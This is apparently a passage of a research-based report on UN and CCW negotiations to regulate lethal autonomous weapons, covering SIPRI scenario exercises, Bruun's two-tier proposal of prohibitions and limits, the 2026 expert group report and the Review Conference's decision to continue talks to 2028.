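Both sides agreed that users must know the area and be reasonably certain that it will not change materially after activation, but they disagreed about control. Many participants thought users must be able to supervise an attack and cancel it until the last minute. Some of them would accept a weapon that didn't allow this only in narrow cases, such as an attack on a large, fixed military installation with no civilians nearby. A jammed Alpha-100 searching for moving tanks would probably not qualify, even though most participants had tolerated the base case. Others thought constant supervision was desirable but not legally necessary, provided users could still exercise judgement about the situation.

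Views also differed on traceability, the ability to trace a use of force back to the people responsible. Austria wants those who authorise an attack to be able to trace its outcome back to human agency. According to Bruun, the United States objects that IHL contains no such requirement. About half the participants would ban the machine-learning systems in the scenarios because investigators could not explain how the software reached its results. The other half thought clear roles and limits on use would suffice.

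But everyone seemed to agree that armed forces should not use an autonomous weapon unless they can trace earlier decisions, including those made in programming and testing. An army could meet this standard by recording who approved the target profile, the tests and the mission, without explaining every calculation. The standard gives states something practical to negotiate, though it does not settle the legal question the United States raises.

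### Human agency as the basis for both tiers

Participants agreed that people should make targeting decisions, whatever they thought of particular weapons. Bruun therefore proposes basing both tiers on human agency, by which she means users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. She counts developers, the people who label training data, and commanders as users, because many of the decisions behind a strike are made long before launch.

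Tier 1 would prohibit, in all circumstances, designs and uses that undermine this ability. Participants came closest to agreeing on the example of a weapon that keeps learning to recognise targets after activation, because it could change its criteria without the user's knowledge. Experts at SIPRI's 2022 workshop had been divided on such weapons, but they were a different group, so the contrast does not show that anyone changed their mind. The ban might also be easy to accept because few armed forces would have to give anything up. Bruun notes that in most known military uses of machine learning, the learning stops before deployment.

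Many participants thought that few, if any, technical features were inherently unlawful, because strict limits on use could often compensate for a weakness. Bruun therefore expects states to agree on the limits and requirements in tier 2 sooner than on prohibitions. Participants broadly supported three requirements.

Users would need technical knowledge of the weapon, including what triggers it, how often it fails in different surroundings and what data its makers used to train it. Developers would therefore have to test it realistically, and operators would need training. Users would also need detailed, current knowledge of the target area and of civilian movements around it. States would have to set out who is responsible for each stage, from programming and procurement to planning and launch. They could specify, for instance, what developers must know about where soldiers will use the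 weapon. Bruun leaves open whether these measures should be legal obligations or good practice.

Tier 2 could also restrict combinations of weapon type and place of use. States that cannot agree to ban machine learning or to exclude all populated areas might still agree not to use a machine-learning weapon where civilians may be present. The CCW's incendiary weapons protocol already restricts a combination of this kind.

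Participants who judge an autonomous weapon by its results and those who think IHL requires human judgement both favour human agency, but they would apply it differently. Both groups could support operator training and a careful study of the target area. They would disagree about a jammed Alpha-100 over an empty combat zone, because one group might see that preparation as sufficient control and the other would want someone able to stop the attack.

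The concept is less helpful to people who object on ethical grounds. If engineers made the Beta-100 highly predictable and commanders confined it to a small, well-observed trench, it might satisfy Bruun's definition, but it would still be a machine selecting people to kill, which some participants considered dehumanising. She recognises part of this problem. Participants often gave ethical reasons for wanting a ban but rarely explained them, so she recommends that states spell out their ethical concerns and decide what role these should play.

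### The limits of the method

Ethics may have been neglected partly because most participants were IHL lawyers and SIPRI had designed the scenarios largely to provoke legal debate. Bruun also acknowledges that some participants had less time and staff to prepare than others. She warns that scenarios can help to normalise autonomous weapons. While people are discussing how long the Beta-100 may fly, they are not asking whether it should exist. She recommends combining scenarios with other methods, including work that starts from principles.

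UNIDIR has since produced a much larger set of scenarios, which addresses some of these problems. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, an article UNIDIR published in July 2026, introduces the 43 scenarios, which cover land, sea and air in wars between states and wars with armed groups. Bruun starts with a weapon and asks what limits it needs, while *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) starts with a military mission and treats an autonomous weapon as only one possible way to carry it out. Users can then make conditions better, worse or uncertain, for example by changing the reliability of intelligence or the number of civilians nearby.

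Ready-made scenarios should help governments that lack the resources to write their own. Because Persi Paoli and colleagues leave out weapon specifications, states can apply their own systems and doctrine without revealing secrets. But two governments may reach different conclusions because they assumed different weapons, so the guide tells users to record what they add. In the Stockholm exercise, by contrast, everyone assessed the same weapon. The compendium states that including a use does not endorse it, but Bruun's concern about normalisation remains, since the discussion still begins with how someone might use the weapon.

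The compendium contains questions but no legal conclusions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Stockholm results. However, Persi Paoli and colleagues report from UNIDIR's earlier consultations that states may not be ready to agree on one interpretation of IHL but are very interested in concrete measures to help them comply with it. This supports Bruun's expectation that requirements will come before prohibitions. The support is not wholly independent, because Yasmin Afina, who wrote up the regional consultations and co-wrote the compendium, is one of the 22 experts Bruun thanks.

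## How far have the talks got, and what could make them succeed?

In 2024, the year of the Stockholm exercise, the governments in Geneva began drafting prohibitions and limits of their own. The expert group adopted the resulting text in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had weakened it. In November the treaty's parties gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, but they did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

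### The rolling text

In den Bosch proposed the rolling text at the group's second session of 2024, using states' proposals and the group's earlier work. In 2025, in den Bosch described the draft as having five "boxes": a working definition of the weapon, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility. Delegations began 2026 with the version of 18 December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). "GGE on LAWS" is the expert group's official abbreviation.

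The third box contains both tiers. It prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibits attacks on civilians, and any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. It then lists the limits, most of them as things states "should" do. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission, for example by learning in real time. The fourth box adds legal reviews, realistic testing, training and steps to reduce bias, including bias in data.

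Some of this wording leaves old disputes unsettled. For example, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. An Alpha-100 that nobody can call back might therefore be acceptable if it destroys itself after two hours. Germany's reading of precautions would allow that, while the ICRC wants people to be able to intervene.

### The dispute over human control

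The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of judgement and control required can vary with the situation, so a ship defending itself against missiles in open water might need less supervision than a munition over a road that civilians use. "Judgement" and "control" appeal to different camps, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch, while "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards.

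In March 2025, most delegations in the room wanted to keep the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" or something similar, according to Varella (2025) in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*. Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty. The United States argued that if a computer's decision saves civilian lives, using the computer is the more ethical choice. Varella replies that drones were also supposed to be precise, yet they have killed thousands of civilians. The American argument depends on the weapon working as promised, and the drone comparison is a good reason to doubt such promises. But people were piloting those drones, so the comparison cannot show what removing the pilots would do.

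The argument over "lethal" also continued. Russia said the word covered killing or, at most, injuring people, but not damaging objects. Norway objected that this could restrict the talks to anti-personnel weapons. The December draft kept "lethal" in the weapon's name but, as Reaching Critical Will noted, no longer defined the word. Under the draft, a weapon counted even if it could be used without killing anyone. In den Bosch also restored "identify" to the list of functions and added that a weapon still counts when an operator has set its target parameters.

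He also moved the human-control requirement from the box on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This answered the objection that international humanitarian law does not mention human control, but made the requirement look more like a new obligation.

In March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations considered the alternative too weak. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard meets today's challenges, whether or not its wording already appears in IHL. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which delegations reach agreement by deleting paragraphs.

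### What the expert group adopted

Before the final session, which began on 31 August, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper listing what states should keep in the draft report. The list included the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, the paragraph on human judgement and control, and a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

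The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. In den Bosch had "stopped the clock" that afternoon, a diplomatic device for finishing late. The report contains a definition, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting that month, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

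Human Rights Watch describes the report as "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states responsible. They and others insisted on changes that:

- removed references to the design and development of weapons;
- narrowed the scope from international law in general to IHL;
- cut the reference to ethical considerations;
- removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

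Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria gave a similar account. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Austria and Human Rights Watch both still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations.

The definition fared better. Before the report's adoption, In den Bosch explained how he understood it in a session that the United Nations transcribed. He said the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had declined to base it on what the weapon was designed to do. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. The Alpha-100 chooses among any tanks it finds, so it counts as an autonomous weapon. A missile that a commander fires at a particular column of tanks might not, because a person has already chosen the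 group.

The compromise on human control is harder to judge. In the transcripts, Türkiye's delegate and in den Bosch both refer to "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted wording, "human" describes only the judgement. The United States could then accept the phrase without endorsing "human control", while other states could still read "control" as control by people.

Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. It said that even the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect obligations a state already has, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise control. The states that joined the consensus therefore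 disagree about the text's purpose.

### Two more years

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements, "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument, and decide by consensus how to continue. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for the subject at the conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. His proposal was also for a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it.

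The conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a Reuters report, Farge (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and that negotiators spent hours overnight on a handful of words. Big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed a commitment to binding rules.

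The parties kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a protocol. They agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which was only for "elements of an instrument". But a political declaration could fulfil it, and any party can still block the result.

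Those involved judged the outcome differently. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

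### How many states want a treaty?

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states, 39 of them CCW parties, supported a statement that the draft was "a sufficient basis" for fulfilling the mandate (ICT4Peace, *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). The number backing negotiations passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them that August. Its highest published count is in its November headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

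| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42, including 39 parties | The draft as a sufficient basis for the mandate | SIPRI |
| March 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the draft | Varella |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 parties | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions | A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
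| Mid-November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

The September figure is about 55 per cent of the treaty's 128 parties, a majority, as Human Rights Watch points out. The figure of 98 fits Reuters's "around 100" and the Guardian's "more than 100", although journalists may have relied on the campaign's count. Agreeing to negotiate and wanting a binding result are different positions, so the rise from 76 to 98 does not necessarily mean that 22 governments changed their minds in ten weeks.

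The UN resolution called for negotiations on an instrument without requiring a treaty, so states could vote for it without supporting one. At least 35 of the 163 states that voted for it are not CCW parties. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. In the CCW, even if all 98 treaty supporters were parties, 30 others would have to agree or at least not object.

### Did limits come more easily than prohibitions?

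As of early December 2026, Bruun appears to have published no comment on the September report or the November decision. In June 2024 she had seen growing agreement that there should be two tiers, but not on what to put in them. Two years later, states had agreed on some content for both, though much of it repeats existing law.

After the Stockholm exercise, Bruun also expected states to agree on limits and requirements sooner than on prohibitions. The lack of new bans supports that expectation. In August the ICRC was still asking states to prohibit weapons that target people directly, which suggests the draft was far from including such a ban. Participants in the exercise had come closest to agreeing on a ban on weapons that keep learning after activation. But the December 2025 draft did not list real-time learning among its prohibitions, and said only that states "should" prevent it from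 changing a mission.

But states readily accepted prohibitions that repeat existing law, such as the one on inherently indiscriminate weapons, while some of the requirements failed. Traceability is missing from the final report. Everyone in Stockholm seemed to support it in some form, but the United States does not consider it part of IHL. The 2026 result suggests that states mainly resisted rules that added to existing law, whether those rules were prohibitions or requirements.

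### Concerns beyond the law

In her June 2024 article, Bruun draws a third lesson from earlier treaties, which is that states can base an agreement on concerns other than IHL "if there is will (and a need)". States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered the mines inhumane. They could likewise consider human rights, ethics or international security when regulating autonomous weapons.

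Bruun qualifies this lesson. She finds that national interests, particularly how useful states think a weapon is, have shaped the final treaties more than anything else. The CCW's outright prohibitions mainly cover weapons that armed forces did not want, such as blinding lasers. When states could not agree on restrictions for more useful weapons, supporters of stricter rules negotiated outside the CCW and produced the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

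The events of 2026 fit her warning better than they fit the lesson. Negotiators cut the reference to ethics and narrowed the report to IHL. Activists accuse Russia and the United States, which both develop AI weapons, of wanting fewer restrictions. Russia argues on humanitarian grounds that these weapons can reduce harm, and it may believe this even though the argument also serves its interests. But military interest alone does not determine a government's position. The United Kingdom also reads IHL as allowing extensive autonomy, yet it welcomed the September report and wanted a mandate that built on it.

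### What could make the next round succeed

Bruun's work contains three pieces of advice for the new talks. States should first agree which concerns they want an instrument to address. In September they nearly settled this by deleting the other concerns from the final report, which deals only with international humanitarian law. But governments with ethical objections can raise them again, and the same argument could take up much of the next two years.

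Second, she recommends in the 2024 report that states explain their ethical concerns. A government that considers autonomous attacks on people undignified needs to say whether greater accuracy would change its mind. If not, no limit on time or area can satisfy that government, and negotiators would do better to discuss a ban openly.

States should also specify which combinations of weapon, target and surroundings are problematic. The December 2025 draft lists each limit separately and doesn't link, for example, the use of machine learning to the presence of civilians. A rule on that combination might restrict armed forces less than a general ban, which matters if Bruun is right about national interests.

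None of this removes the veto. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters could then agree a treaty without Russia or the United States, but they would lose the main advantage of the current forum, which is that all the major military powers take part. A separate treaty also does not guarantee lasting commitment. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) notes that several countries have recently withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty. Bruun describes how earlier negotiations moved elsewhere but does not recommend that these talks do the same.

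Two of Bruun's colleagues, Blanchard and Goussac, offer a way to preserve the work in either case. In a September 2025 report for SIPRI, they advise states that want an instrument to build on the rolling text, whatever the instrument's legal status and wherever states negotiate it. They interviewed representatives from all the UN's regional groups and found that governments' positions were more varied than the public debate suggested. Some of the choices concern timing, forum and legitimacy, so arguing only for or against a treaty can hide possible compromises.

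### AI advisers and the companies that build them

Even a successful agreement on autonomous weapons would leave out many military uses of AI. For example, if software recommends a target and an officer approves it within seconds, the weapon falls outside the usual definition because a human intervened, even though the officer may have had no real chance to check the recommendation. Bruun and Blanchard compared such advisory systems with autonomous weapons in a June 2025 report, which SIPRI presented in Geneva that September. In a separate report, Blanchard and Goussac recommend that policy on autonomous weapons take account of the risks the two technologies share.

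The UN will hold separate dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, the same years in which CCW states are supposed to develop their instrument on autonomous weapons. This will give governments an opportunity to connect the two subjects. But merging them completely could slow both down, because states have not yet agreed what the wider discussions on military AI should produce.

The wider debate has also led Bruun to study the companies involved. According to SIPRI (2026), she and Blanchard briefed diplomats in New York about the military AI industry on 19 October 2026. On 26 November they published an essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (SIPRI, 2026), mainly about UN General Assembly discussions and a series of international summits on military AI. They welcome companies' technical knowledge but warn that consultation can turn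 into undue influence over policies and standards. Governments may keep the formal right to decide but still depend on companies to tell them what is technically possible. Bruun and Blanchard therefore want states to set the terms of companies' involvement and to know enough to judge what companies tell them.

The same risk could arise in the CCW talks if, for instance, governments had to rely on a manufacturer's figures to decide how reliable a weapon must be. But companies do not always push for looser rules. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.
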